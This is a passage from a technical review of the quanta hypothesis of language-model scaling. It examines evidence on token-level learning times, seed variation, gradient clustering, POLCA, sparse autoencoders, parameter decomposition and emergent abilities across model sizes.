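In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine training runs to the original one for each of five Pythia sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. That makes ten runs per size, each with 154 saved checkpoints. The broad course of training was consistent across seeds. Models of all sizes began to give non-random answers around step 1,000, or roughly 2 billion tokens, close to the point where Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads begin to form. But the runs agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, and two of the 410-million-parameter runs had sudden spikes in their loss. With only one run per size, it would be easy to mistake the peculiarities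 of such a run for an effect of scale.

The disagreement between seeds also varies by type of token. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the full forecasts of different runs at each token. It measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra loss from using one model's forecast when another's is correct. After an initial phase of nearly uniform forecasts, the runs converged sharply, diverged sharply and then slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did.

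Frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", converged faster and more reliably than rare tokens and content words. This complicates the search for quanta, because the late quanta should appear on rare tokens, where the curve from a single run is least trustworthy.

### A learning time for every token

In the largest study of single-token losses, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues analysed more than 110 training runs at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. They wanted to know whether the power law in the mean loss comes from the general dynamics of training, from power laws in the losses on single tokens, or from models learning different tokens at different times.

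They fitted the loss on each token with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. If x is the position along the axis, the formula is

loss(x) ≈ final loss + drop/(1 + exp(λ(x − τ)))

The drop is the total decrease in the token's loss, in bits or nats. The learning time, τ, is the centre of the fall, and λ is its sharpness. The middle 80 percent of the drop takes 4.4/λ, so halving λ doubles the width of the fall.

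The steepness of this curve at each point forms a bump, which Wang and colleagues call a learning pulse. The pulse is centred on τ, and its area equals the drop in loss. The rate at which the mean loss falls is the average of all the tokens' pulses. The researchers then replaced each token's pulse with the average pulse, shifted to that token's learning time. If the average of these shifted pulses still matches the measured rate, the shape of the mean curve depends mainly on how many tokens the model learns at each point, rather than on differences between individual pulses.

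They carried out this test along three axes:

| Axis | Models | Training data | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens | One main run, plus two to compare individual tokens |
| Amount of data | 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens | 50 |
| Model size | About 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens | 60 |

Many of these models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token, so Wang and colleagues measured model size by the computation needed per token. The study trained its largest model by parameter count, with 6 billion parameters, on only 10 billion tokens. Its longest training run, on 300 billion tokens, used a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

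On all three axes, the rebuilt rate closely matched the measured one, and the distribution of learning times had a long tail that roughly followed a power law. The models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later. The researchers repeated the test with ordinary dense models, which use all their parameters (here 19 million) on every token. Across four combinations of training data and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), the rebuilt rate explained 95.5 to 98.8 percent of the variation in the measured rate.

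The step axis gives the best evidence because it follows one network through training. On the other two axes, each point comes from a separately trained network, and the researchers tuned the training settings for each budget or model size. An apparent fall in one token's loss could therefore reflect a different seed or setting. The model-size axis also covers only a twelvefold range of computation per token, which is narrow for establishing a power law.

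### Which tokens models learn late

On average, tokens in books, papers and general web text were learned first, mathematics and factual knowledge later, and code last. Rare tokens were learned later than common ones, as the quanta hypothesis would predict.

Wang and colleagues also estimated how much preceding text each token needs, meaning the shortest context that gives 90 percent of the predictive performance of the full context. Tokens that needed longer contexts were learned later, and the trend continued beyond 256 tokens. This fits the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, in which a network needs more data to detect more distant clues. However, the tokens that need long contexts may often be rare, and the researchers examined each factor separately, so it is unclear from their results whether rarity or distance matters more.

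One suggested explanation for the power law is that language has regularities at several levels. Suppose each level has three times as many regularities as the one below, and each regularity is used a quarter as often as those one level down. After l levels, the list contains about 3^l regularities, and those at level l have a frequency proportional to 4^-l. Eliminating l gives the kth regularity a frequency proportional to k^-1.26, so alpha is 0.26. Other factors would give other exponents. This explanation would fill an important gap in the quanta hypothesis, but nobody has measured the factors for real text. It also works only if both factors stay about the same from level to level.

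In this account, the model predicts a token well only after it has learned the last regularity the token requires. The loss on a token that depends on ten regularities could then fall just once, and late. Michaud and colleagues instead suppose that each quantum relevant to a polygenic token separately improves the model's prediction of it. Both are plausible, and a language model could combine skills one way for some tokens and the other way for the rest.

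### Changing the training data

If the learning times are meaningful, they should help to train a model faster. Wang and colleagues trained a reference model with 290 million parameters and estimated the learning times of a billion randomly chosen tokens. A model has to read a whole passage to predict its last word, so they could not train on chosen tokens alone. Instead, they ranked passages by the share of tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. From step 2,000 on, they trained on more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest-ranked ones. The loss on the validation set, text kept out of training, fell 11 percent faster than with the original mixture.

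This result is evidence that the learning times predict something, but the gain does not depend on learning in steps. In a second experiment, the researchers fitted a smooth power law to the loss on each passage and chose the passages with the largest predicted improvement. Training was about 1.12 times as fast, almost the same gain as before. Prioritizing passages whose loss is about to fall should help whether the loss falls suddenly or gradually.

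A test on artificial data gave larger effects. A small transformer learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, modulo 23, with the loss computed only on the answer. When all lengths were equally common, the model mastered short expressions before long ones, and the mean loss fell roughly in a straight line rather than as a power law. The distribution of difficulty evidently shaped the mean curve, just as equally common items produced an exponential curve for Hutter's memorising learner.

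The researchers then resumed this training at three points. Each time, they moved 10 percentage points of the training mixture from examples the model had learned early to those it would otherwise have learned next. The model reached a target loss 2.3 times as fast as with the original mixture when training resumed from step 100,000, and 5.6 times as fast when it resumed from step 300,000. The loss on single examples fell earlier, but the height of their pulses did not change consistently.

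Wang and colleagues also swapped in wrong answers for some examples that the reference model never learned. Over the next 10,000 steps, the validation loss was almost the same as without them. They conclude that examples far beyond a model's current ability are no more informative than noise. This is right about the loss over those 10,000 steps. But Barak and colleagues found that a network can make steady progress on a parity long before its loss improves, so any damage to such hidden progress might affect the loss only after the experiment ended.

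### What a good sigmoid fit can show

A sigmoid always has one fall between two plateaus, so fitting one to a token's loss gives a learning time even if the loss has no distinct step. The formula can also fit gradual curves very well. The middle of a very wide sigmoid is almost a straight line. If the sigmoid's centre lies well before the start of training, the part within training is almost an exponential decay, the curve expected from gradually learned skills. A good fit is evidence of a step only if the fitted fall is narrow and both plateaus lie within the observed range. Wang and colleagues say they use the sigmoid to extract the main learning event from noisy data, and do not claim that losses follow its exact shape.

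The argument that single-token losses do not follow power laws relies on representative curves. The figures of 95.5 to 98.8 percent measure how well the method rebuilds the mean curve, not whether a sigmoid fits a single token's loss better than a gradual curve does.

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, another 2026 study, found no obvious shared shape in the single-token loss curves of OLMo-2, an openly released language model, trained on several amounts of data. The curves varied widely and were often noisy. A power law fitted a substantial fraction of them well, and the familiar power law in the mean loss appeared only after averaging enough tokens. This is hard to reconcile with a common learning pulse, but the two studies may partly be describing similar curves in different ways, since a wide sigmoid and a power law can both seem to fit noisy data. A fair comparison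 would fit both shapes to the same tokens and test them on checkpoints left out of the fitting. Other researchers can now do this with the loss curves of a million tokens that Wang and colleagues have published.

The common pulse depends on averaging. Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into 40 groups by learning time and found that the groups' average pulses were very similar. The averages for seven kinds of text, from web pages to code, also had almost the same shape. Groups can have the same average even if their tokens differ greatly, as long as each group contains a similar mixture of narrow and wide falls. The result justifies using one average pulse to rebuild the mean loss, but it does not show that most tokens follow that pulse.

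Their published examples also have a selection problem. They divided training into ten intervals and used a fixed rule to pick five tokens with a strong signal from each. These 50 curves mostly look like steps, but they were selected from about a million. Saphra's objection applies here as it did to the Pythia curves. The best answer is that the loss on the same tokens fell at similar times and in similar ways in three independent runs, which noise would not produce. But those tokens were again representative cases, so they don't show how many tokens behave this way.

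Michaud's less consistent result came from a model with about a ninth as many parameters. Fehlauer and colleagues found more consistency across seeds in larger models, so the two results could both be right. Repeating the seed comparison on a random sample of tokens at both model sizes would test this directly.

The loss on many tokens may have no complete step to measure. Wang and colleagues distinguish tokens the model has learned, tokens it learns early or late in training, and tokens it never learns. They also allow the fitted loss to rise, because models sometimes forget. In one analysis of the arithmetic task, they kept the 5,955 of 10,000 examples whose learning time fell within the observed range in two different runs. They give no comparable share for natural text, where that share would matter more.

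### The width of the falls

The width of the falls is a better test than the quality of the fit. In both the two-weight example and exponential decay, a rarer skill follows the same course more slowly, so under both accounts late falls should be wider than early ones on an ordinary time axis, in proportion to their learning times.

The two models predict falls of different lengths. If the excess loss on a token has halved by step 100,000, its fall from 90 to 10 percent of its starting value takes about 317,000 steps under exponential decay and about 44,000 steps with two weights that both start at 0.01. A fall of a few thousand steps at that stage would be too short for either model.

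Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the falls hardly widen. On the arithmetic task, they plotted sharpness against learning time for single examples and found no strong trend. For natural text, the evidence is that the 40 average pulses are similar. If most single tokens behave like those averages, this is strong evidence against simple exponential decay. It would also mean that the quanta hypothesis needs more than its simplest explanation of learning times, which is that rarer skills go through the same process more slowly.

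Prerequisites could explain the constant width. The loss on a late token might start to fall only after the model has learned other things, and then fall at the normal speed. The experiment with extra training examples fits this explanation, because the falls came earlier without becoming steeper. In the two-weight example, using a skill more often would make the fall both earlier and steeper.

Noise could also explain the narrow sigmoids. If the loss on a token jumps between two checkpoints and stays near its new level for a while, the best-fitting sigmoid will be narrow, whether the jump comes early or late. Upward and downward jumps largely cancel in the mean, so rebuilding the mean curve would not reveal them. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it would scatter the learning times fairly evenly over training, and learning times became rarer as the mean loss levelled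 off. But it could still make a typical fall look narrower than it is. Averaging curves over many seeds would remove this noise, although it would also widen a real step if the step came at different times in different runs.

### Different learning times and discrete skills

The main result of the 2026 study is that models learn different tokens at different times, and that the distribution of these times largely determines the shape of the mean loss curve. This claim is weaker than the claim that models learn discrete skills, and it is much better supported.

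The power law in the learning times cannot support the stronger claim, because the same power law appears whether the loss on each token falls in a sudden step or decays exponentially. The mean loss also has the same exponent in both cases. At alpha = 0.4, the number of tokens learned per training step and the rate of loss reduction both fall as t^-1.29 in either case. These two rates should agree whenever skills have a wide range of learning times.

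The result is evidence against accounts in which all tokens improve together, as common and rare features did in Chen and colleagues' superposition experiment. If tokens in language models mostly improved together, their learning times would not vary so widely or depend so clearly on frequency and context length. The one-third law may still describe how the loss on a token shrinks after its main drop.

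Sharp drops in the loss on single tokens would be better evidence for discrete skills than differences in when tokens are learned. But gradual changes inside a network can also produce sharp drops, as in the parity experiments, so many tokens could show them even if the model has no set of indivisible skills.

In Michaud's weak quanta hypothesis of 2026, the importance of subtasks still follows a power law, but models learn only some of them abruptly. This fits the mixture of abrupt, gradual and noisy curves more easily than the original hypothesis does, but it is harder to test unless someone can predict which subtasks models will learn abruptly.

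To look for all-or-nothing learning, researchers could train many copies of a model with different seeds and compare their losses on the same token at the point in training when the average loss on that token has fallen halfway. If the skill is all-or-nothing, the losses should form two groups, one near the level before the fall and one near the level after it. If learning is gradual and the runs keep roughly the same pace, the losses should cluster in the middle. PolyPythias has ten runs per model size, which is enough for a start, but after step 1,000 the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Only one checkpoint would fall within the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. To observe the loss falling on a single token, researchers would need to save the models far more often.

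## Taking trained models apart: the search for the skills themselves

Almost any loss curve is consistent with some list of hidden skills. If researchers could find the quanta inside a trained model without looking at its loss curves, they could measure how often the model uses each one and predict which tokens should improve together.

### Grouping tokens by their gradients

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues made a first attempt to find the skills inside a trained model. Their method starts from the gradient of the loss on a single token. This gradient is a list with one number per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. If a model predicts two tokens with the same internal parts, the same parameters should matter for both, so the two gradients should point in similar directions.

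They chose 10,000 tokens from the test set of the Pile on which the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters, had a loss below 0.1 nats, which means it gave each of these tokens a probability of more than 90 percent. The model may have learned no skill for tokens it predicts badly, and the researchers guessed that very well-predicted tokens were more likely to be monogenic.

They computed one gradient for each token, leaving out the vocabulary tables and normalisation layers, and scaled it to length 1. They compared all of the roughly 50 million pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for those at right angles. For example, (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, while (0, 0, 5) has a similarity of 0 to both.

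The last step was spectral clustering, which treats the tokens as a network with stronger links between more similar tokens, and looks for groups with strong internal links and weak links to other groups. The researchers have to choose the number of groups in advance. With 400 groups, the average group has 25 tokens.

Many of the groups made sense, though not all. In one, the model was continuing number sequences, so the examples shared a rule even though the predicted numbers differed. In another, it was predicting line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. In most groups, the model predicted the same token in every example, usually in similar contexts. For a model trained on TinyStories, one group consisted of predictions of "time" after "Once upon a".

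Groups in which the correct next token is always the same are hard to interpret. Predictions with the same correct answer require similar changes to the model's output, so their gradients can be similar even if the model reached the answer in different ways. Michaud and colleagues also left out tokens that completed a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, partly because such tokens are very common and partly because the method had failed to group them together in early trials. This kind of copying is the best-documented abruptly learned skill, so the method may well miss others.

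### The sizes of the groups

If each group corresponds to a quantum, Pythia's exponent implies that group size should fall with rank at a slope of about −1.08 on logarithmic axes. Because the choice of 400 groups was arbitrary, Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering with many numbers of groups and measured the slope of the envelope of the resulting size curves. The slope was −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the prediction.

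A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 means an alpha between 0.04 and 0.44, a range that allows very different scaling curves. Halving the excess loss takes about 5 times as many quanta if alpha is 0.44, and more than 30 million times as many if it is 0.04.

The researchers also tried the method on their parity task, where they knew the true slope was −1.4. It returned about −1.1, an error of 0.3, even though the network's subtasks really were separate. If the estimate for language had the same bias, the true slope would be about −1.5 and the agreement would disappear. But the bias could be different for language. In simulations with artificial gradients, the error was about 0.2, and the slope of any one curve depended on the number of groups and the range of ranks.

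Ten thousand tokens are also too few for this measurement. Suppose the model had learned 1,000 quanta with the predicted frequencies. The hundredth most frequent would account for about 12 tokens in the sample and the thousandth for about one, so much of the slope would depend on tiny groups of tokens. Because the sample contains only well-predicted tokens, it also leaves out those that contribute most of the mean loss.

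Word frequencies have a slope of about −1, which could explain the measured slope more simply. Most groups contained a single predicted token, so sorting the sample by predicted token, without any gradients, might give a similar slope. That comparison would show whether the gradients add anything to the measurement. Michaud and colleagues describe their method as neither very principled nor scalable, and call the match with theory very rough.

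### Splitting the loss on one token

Gradient clustering puts each token in exactly one group, although most tokens seem to depend on several skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to remove this restriction with projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA), which splits the change in each token's loss into parts before looking for groups.

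Between two checkpoints, all the parameters move at once. If the move is small, the change in a token's loss is approximately the sum of each parameter's gradient times the distance it moved. The sum can also be taken over any set of perpendicular directions that covers the space of parameters. Suppose the loss on a token has a slope of −3 along one direction and +2 along another, and the model moves by 0.1 along both. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2, so the token's loss falls by 0.1. POLCA records the two contributions separately, with a correction for the curvature of the loss.

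A token's projected loss along a direction is the sum of that direction's contributions over all of training. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues then grouped tokens with similar projected loss curves. A token can therefore belong to different groups for different skills.

They tested this on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves largely separated the four digit positions of the answer, because the network learned them at different times. But it did not isolate carrying, since only 51 percent of the tokens in even the best group involved a carry. With POLCA, the best group was 97 percent carries and contained 74 percent of all carries that the clustering did not set aside as outliers.

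They also trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group was "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, two groups moved in opposite ways. One contained noun phrases that rename something just mentioned, as in "Paris, the capital of France", and the other contained similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Training that helped with one kind of phrase apparently made the other harder to predict for a while. The quanta hypothesis does not allow for such setbacks, which also appeared in the Sakana study of number names.

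### What POLCA may impose

The results depend partly on the choice of directions. Every 200 steps in the addition experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues picked the direction in which the mean loss curved most sharply, out of those perpendicular to the ones already chosen, for a total of 50. They dropped any direction along which the mean loss rose overall. For each remaining direction, they also dropped the tokens whose projected loss rose, on average almost half of the 5,000. The remaining curves are bound to look more like learning than the full set did.

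When the researchers repeated the analysis with random directions, the best group was still 90 percent carries, although it captured fewer of them. The carrying result therefore doesn't depend much on how the directions were chosen. It does benefit from repeated attempts, because POLCA's score is the best from up to 50 sets of groups, while the ordinary loss curves provide only one set. But when the researchers followed 50 individual weights instead of directions, the best group was only 79 percent carries, so repeated attempts may explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

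The evidence for hidden breakthroughs depends more on which directions are chosen. By the researchers' measure, 35 percent of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the mean loss had already levelled off, compared with 3 percent when the directions were random. Skills may form along directions of high curvature, as Kangaslahti and colleagues suppose. But the loss also changes unusually quickly along such directions, so choosing them may favour curves with sharp bends.

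Their measure of a breakthrough adds to the doubt because it finds the point where a curve bends most, which even a gradual curve has. The 35 percent figure therefore shows when the bends happened, but not how abrupt they were.

A token's projected loss can also change differently from its actual loss. If the projected loss along one direction drops suddenly and nothing offsets it, the actual loss must drop too. In the English model, the average actual loss of these groups stayed smooth. Either the hidden drops were small, or they happened at different times on different tokens, or other directions offset them. Only the first two possibilities fit the quanta hypothesis well. POLCA gives good evidence that tokens share components of learning, as a theory of polygenic tokens requires, but it doesn't show that those components are all-or-nothing.

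### Features that keep splitting

Sparse autoencoders break down a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token, whereas gradient clustering and POLCA are based on how the loss responds to the weights. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few entries. Its training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the total activity of the entries. Researchers can often describe an entry in words because it is active only in certain kinds of text.

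At first sight, these dictionaries support the quanta hypothesis. A small dictionary reduces its error most by covering the features that appear most often, and larger ones tend to add rarer features, roughly in order of frequency. Under the hypothesis, a network learns its quanta in a similar order.

However, one entry often splits into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows, so the entries are not stable units. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) cites this splitting as one reason to look for mechanisms in the weights instead.

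*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), whose corresponding author is Michaud, gives a simple case in which splitting is unavoidable. The activations are points on a circle, so the only feature is an angle. An autoencoder can rebuild every point perfectly with four entries pointing up, down, left and right. But most points then need two entries, and the total activity averages 1.27, when the lowest possible value is 1. With eight evenly spaced entries the average is 1.05, and with sixteen it is 1.01. The autoencoder can always lower its loss a little by adding entries around the circle, so the data don't determine how many there should be.

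Splitting can also distort the frequencies, because a common feature that splits into a hundred entries looks like a hundred rare features. If feature i appears with frequency p_i, and giving it n_i entries leaves an error of p_i × n_i^-r, then the total error for a dictionary of N entries is lowest when n_i is proportional to p_i^(1/(1+r)). When p_i is proportional to i^-(1+alpha), the number of features with an entry depends on whether alpha is above or below r, a comparison like the one in Brill's percolation model. If alpha is below r, the number grows in proportion to N. If alpha is above r, the common features take so many entries that the number grows only as N^((1+r)/(1+alpha)). At alpha = 1 and r = 0.5, a dictionary twice as large covers only 1.7 times as many features.

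### How a model knows where to break a line

Real language models contain such curves. In 2024, Engels and colleagues described circles on which models represent the days of the week. The case most relevant to quanta is breaking lines at a fixed width, one of Michaud and colleagues' own examples.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied this skill in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. Suppose a document has lines of at most 50 characters, and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" brings it to 46, so the word fits. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a line break. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute the number of characters in the line, the width of earlier lines and the length of a word it has not yet written.

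The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged its activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation between the averages. A winding curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would have to be extremely long to keep neighbouring counts apart, and a separate dimension for every count, which would take up too much room.

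When the researchers broke down the same activations into dictionary features, they found ten that covered overlapping stretches of the curve. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Combining the two or three active features recovered the position on the curve quite closely.

An attention head then rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, so it attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a good estimate of the space left. Near the end of the network, the space left and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

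Experiments on the model support this explanation. Removing the six dimensions from an early layer raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations for one count with those for another changed whether the model ended the line.

The result may not fully apply to the 2023 group, which came from a Pythia model with 19 million parameters, because Gurnee and colleagues studied a different model. They say that even tiny models can break lines correctly, but a tiny model may use a cruder method.

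### Can a discrete skill use a continuous quantity?

A continuous representation does not refute the quanta hypothesis, because a network might acquire the whole line-breaking mechanism abruptly even though the mechanism works with a continuous count. The mechanism's output is also close to a yes-or-no decision. Gurnee and colleagues found features late in the network that become active only when the next word would not fit on the line.

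The character-counting mechanism seems able to be partly accurate. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, five attention heads in the first layer account for 93 percent of the variation in the character count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97 percent. A network that used fewer heads for the task, or had less training, could have a rougher count that was still useful.

Suppose the next word is 5 characters too long for the line, and the error in a model's estimate of the space left follows a normal distribution. With a typical error of 10 characters, the estimate is correct about whether the word fits 69 percent of the time. This rises to 84 percent with an error of 5 and 99 percent with an error of 2. If the model's probabilities match these rates, its loss on the line break falls from 0.53 bits to 0.25 and then to 0.01. More accurate counting therefore lowers the loss gradually,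 which partial knowledge of a parity does not do.

Researchers could test how this mechanism develops by sorting line breaks by how far the next word would have overshot the limit, then tracking each group's loss through training. If the mechanism appears all at once with its final precision, the losses should fall together. If its precision improves gradually, the model should learn the large overshoots first and the close cases much later. The mechanism could also appear suddenly and then improve slowly, as on a single cluster in Brill's model.

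The example also makes quanta harder to count. Line breaking could be one quantum, or separate ones for the character count, the line width and the comparison. The ten features are a poor basis for counting quanta because together they describe one curve.

### Dividing up the weights

An autoencoder can keep adding entries because they only have to describe the activations. But a model's weights are a fixed set of numbers, so any parts we divide them into must add up to the original. Braun and colleagues use this constraint in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), where they treat all of a network's parameters as one long vector and look for vectors, one per mechanism, that add up to it. This assumes that mechanisms combine by addition, which was approximately true of the networks in their paper.

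Their training method looks for components that are as simple as possible, with only a few needed on any one input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* describes two successors. One uses smaller building blocks and trains a function to estimate which blocks matter on each input. The other reconstructs the gradients of single examples from a few directions in parameter space. It resembles gradient clustering, except that several directions can contribute to the same example.

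In the most ambitious attempt so far, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) took apart a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. They broke it into subcomponents, each of which belongs to one weight matrix, detects a single pattern in that matrix's input and writes a single pattern to its output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that overlap.

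A subcomponent counts as unneeded on a token if removing it leaves the prediction unchanged, whatever combination of other unneeded subcomponents is removed with it. This condition matters because two parts may cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing even though the model was using each. No one can test every combination, so the training procedure tries random ones and also searches for the most damaging ones.

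The decomposition had about 10,000 active subcomponents, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. Many of the subcomponents were active on coherent kinds of text. Bushnaq and colleagues report less feature splitting than with methods that break down activations. They also changed the model's predictions about emotions by editing its weights by hand.

The decomposition is still far from exact. The original model had a loss of 2.71 nats. Keeping all the subcomponents gave 2.72, but keeping only those the method marked as needed gave between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8 to 12 percent of its training compute. Most of what the model learned after that point therefore depends on parts the method treats as unneeded. Removing them could remove rare skills, or small contributions from many parts at once.

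The search for damaging combinations is more worrying. After 20 search steps, removing unneeded parts added an average of 0.83 nats to the loss, measured against the original model's own forecasts. After 160 steps, it added 25 nats, whereas guessing uniformly among the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary could add at most 10.8. The parts are evidently not independent modules that can be removed at will. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't desirable, but accept that the decomposition is not at all robust at this level.

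A skill that spans several layers must involve several subcomponents, so subcomponents are not quanta either. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group subcomponents into larger units, but rarely used it because most subcomponents were understandable on their own. Some seemed to take part in two unrelated computations. So the method does not yet provide a list of skills to count.

Even with such a list, a power law in the use frequencies might come partly from the method. The training procedure penalises subcomponents that the model needs often, to encourage the decomposition to break them up, and the strength of this penalty could affect how steeply frequency falls with rank. One check would be to repeat the decomposition with different penalty strengths and see whether the slope stays the same.

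Parameter decomposition could also test whether skills appear suddenly. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a single finished model, which cannot show the order in which its parts formed. Researchers could decompose a series of checkpoints, note when each part first becomes important, and use this to predict when the loss on particular tokens should fall. Before trying this on language, they could test it on a network trained on the 500 parities, where the right answer is a separate mechanism for each subtask and a slope of −1.4.

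## Comparing model sizes: from sudden learning to emergence with scale

Researchers can test one prediction of the quanta hypothesis without a list of a model's skills. If models of every size learn the same skills in the same order, a skill that one model learns suddenly during training should also appear suddenly across finished models of increasing size.

### One list, three thresholds

In the derivation of the power law, the number of parameters needed to learn the quantum at rank k is proportional to k, while the data and training steps needed are proportional to k^(1+alpha). At alpha = 0.4, learning a quantum at twice the rank takes twice as many parameters and 2.6 times as much data or training.

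Suppose one network has room for 1,000 quanta and another for 2,000, and both train until they are full. At some step, the larger network learns quantum 1,500, and its loss drops on the tokens that depend on it. The smaller network runs out of room before reaching that quantum, so a comparison of the finished networks will show an ability that only the larger one has.

The argument holds only if both networks learn from the same ordered list of skills. This is one of Michaud and colleagues' conjectures, which they call universality. If the lists differed, the smaller network might have used its capacity for other skills, and we could infer little about what it lacks from the order in which the larger one learned.

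For limited capacity to explain a jump between two networks, the smaller one must also have stopped learning because it had no room for more quanta. If both networks run out of data before they run out of room, they learn the same number of quanta and no jump appears between them. If larger networks learn faster, a jump can appear even though the smaller network had room for the skill and only needed more time. Training the smaller network for longer would show whether it lacked room or time.

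How suddenly performance improves also depends on the task. If the task relies on ten quanta with ranks between 1,000 and 1,050, performance rises from zero to its maximum while the network grows by 5 percent. If the ten have ranks between 1,000 and 100,000 and each helps a little, the same improvement takes a hundredfold increase in size. If the task is impossible without all ten, performance would still jump, but only when the network learned the last of them. Most benchmarks average over hundreds of questions, which networks may become able to answer at very different sizes, so the hypothesis does not predict a jump in every benchmark score.

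### Do different models learn in the same order?

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed ten models from four families through training to find out whether they learn skills in the same order. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and learned from quite different mixtures of text and code. The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints of each model on 91 short tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined several operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model got more than 80 percent of the answers exactly right.

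All ten models learned the tasks in a similar order. They learned copying early, then simple operations such as changing a letter to upper case, then word forms, then translation, and finally a long tail of harder tasks. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 across the 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. A correlation of 0.81 means that two models agree on which of two tasks comes first roughly four times out of five.

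This is good evidence of a shared tendency, but the agreement is too loose to establish a strict order. It also tends to be weaker between models of very different sizes, which is the comparison that matters most here. In the OLMo-2 family, the correlation was 0.93 between the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but 0.72 between those with 1 and 13 billion. Some of the agreement also comes from tasks that models never learned, because these tied for last place in each model's order. Most models never learned the combined tasks that required spelling a word backwards.

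The result depends on how one defines when a model learned a task. When Liu and colleagues used the checkpoint at which a model first reached half of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53. They suggest that a weak model can reach half of a poor best score without being able to do the task. That is plausible. If a model went from complete failure to complete success in one step, both definitions would give the same date, so the large difference suggests that many scores rose gradually or never rose very far.

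In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged no earlier than its component tasks. Simple arithmetic predicts much of this pattern, so it is limited evidence that skills have prerequisites. Suppose a model gets word forms and capital letters each right 85 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets both right about 72 percent of the time. The component tasks have then passed the 80 percent threshold and the combined task has not, even if the model has no further skill to learn.

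The exceptions are harder to explain. In 19 cases, the combined task emerged before one of its components, and in 3 cases before both. All 3 involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task uses phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", which may make it harder than finding the first letter of a single word.

### Does the mean loss determine what a model can do?

If a model's position on the list determines both its mean loss and its abilities, two models with the same mean loss should have the same abilities, whatever their sizes. Du, Zeng and colleagues found this pattern in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted the scores against mean loss, the points from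 all three models fell on the same curves. The results of 28 smaller models, trained on between 33 and 500 billion tokens, mostly fell on these curves too.

Scores improved from the start on eight of the benchmarks. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four test exam questions in English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval), and mathematical word problems in each language. The evidence for this threshold comes from the three larger models, because the 28 smaller ones stayed close to guessing on all four.

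A single ordered list would explain why size stops mattering once we know the loss, but so would any theory in which models of different sizes pass through the same stages, including theories of gradual learning. The shape of the curves isn't evidence for sudden learning either. A quantum far down the list hardly changes the mean loss, so scores on a test of that quantum alone should rise almost vertically on such a plot. The four scores instead climbed gradually past the threshold, so these benchmarks probably depend on many skills. It is less clear why all four should start to improve at the same loss. Du and colleagues suggest that these four benchmarks are harder than the other eight, but they could also share a prerequisite.

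*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports similar thresholds in an artificial recall task. Larger models needed fewer training examples to acquire two abilities, but models of different sizes acquired each ability at about the same loss, one at about 0.065 and the other at a little over 0.1. On one measure, the smallest model's transition came at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

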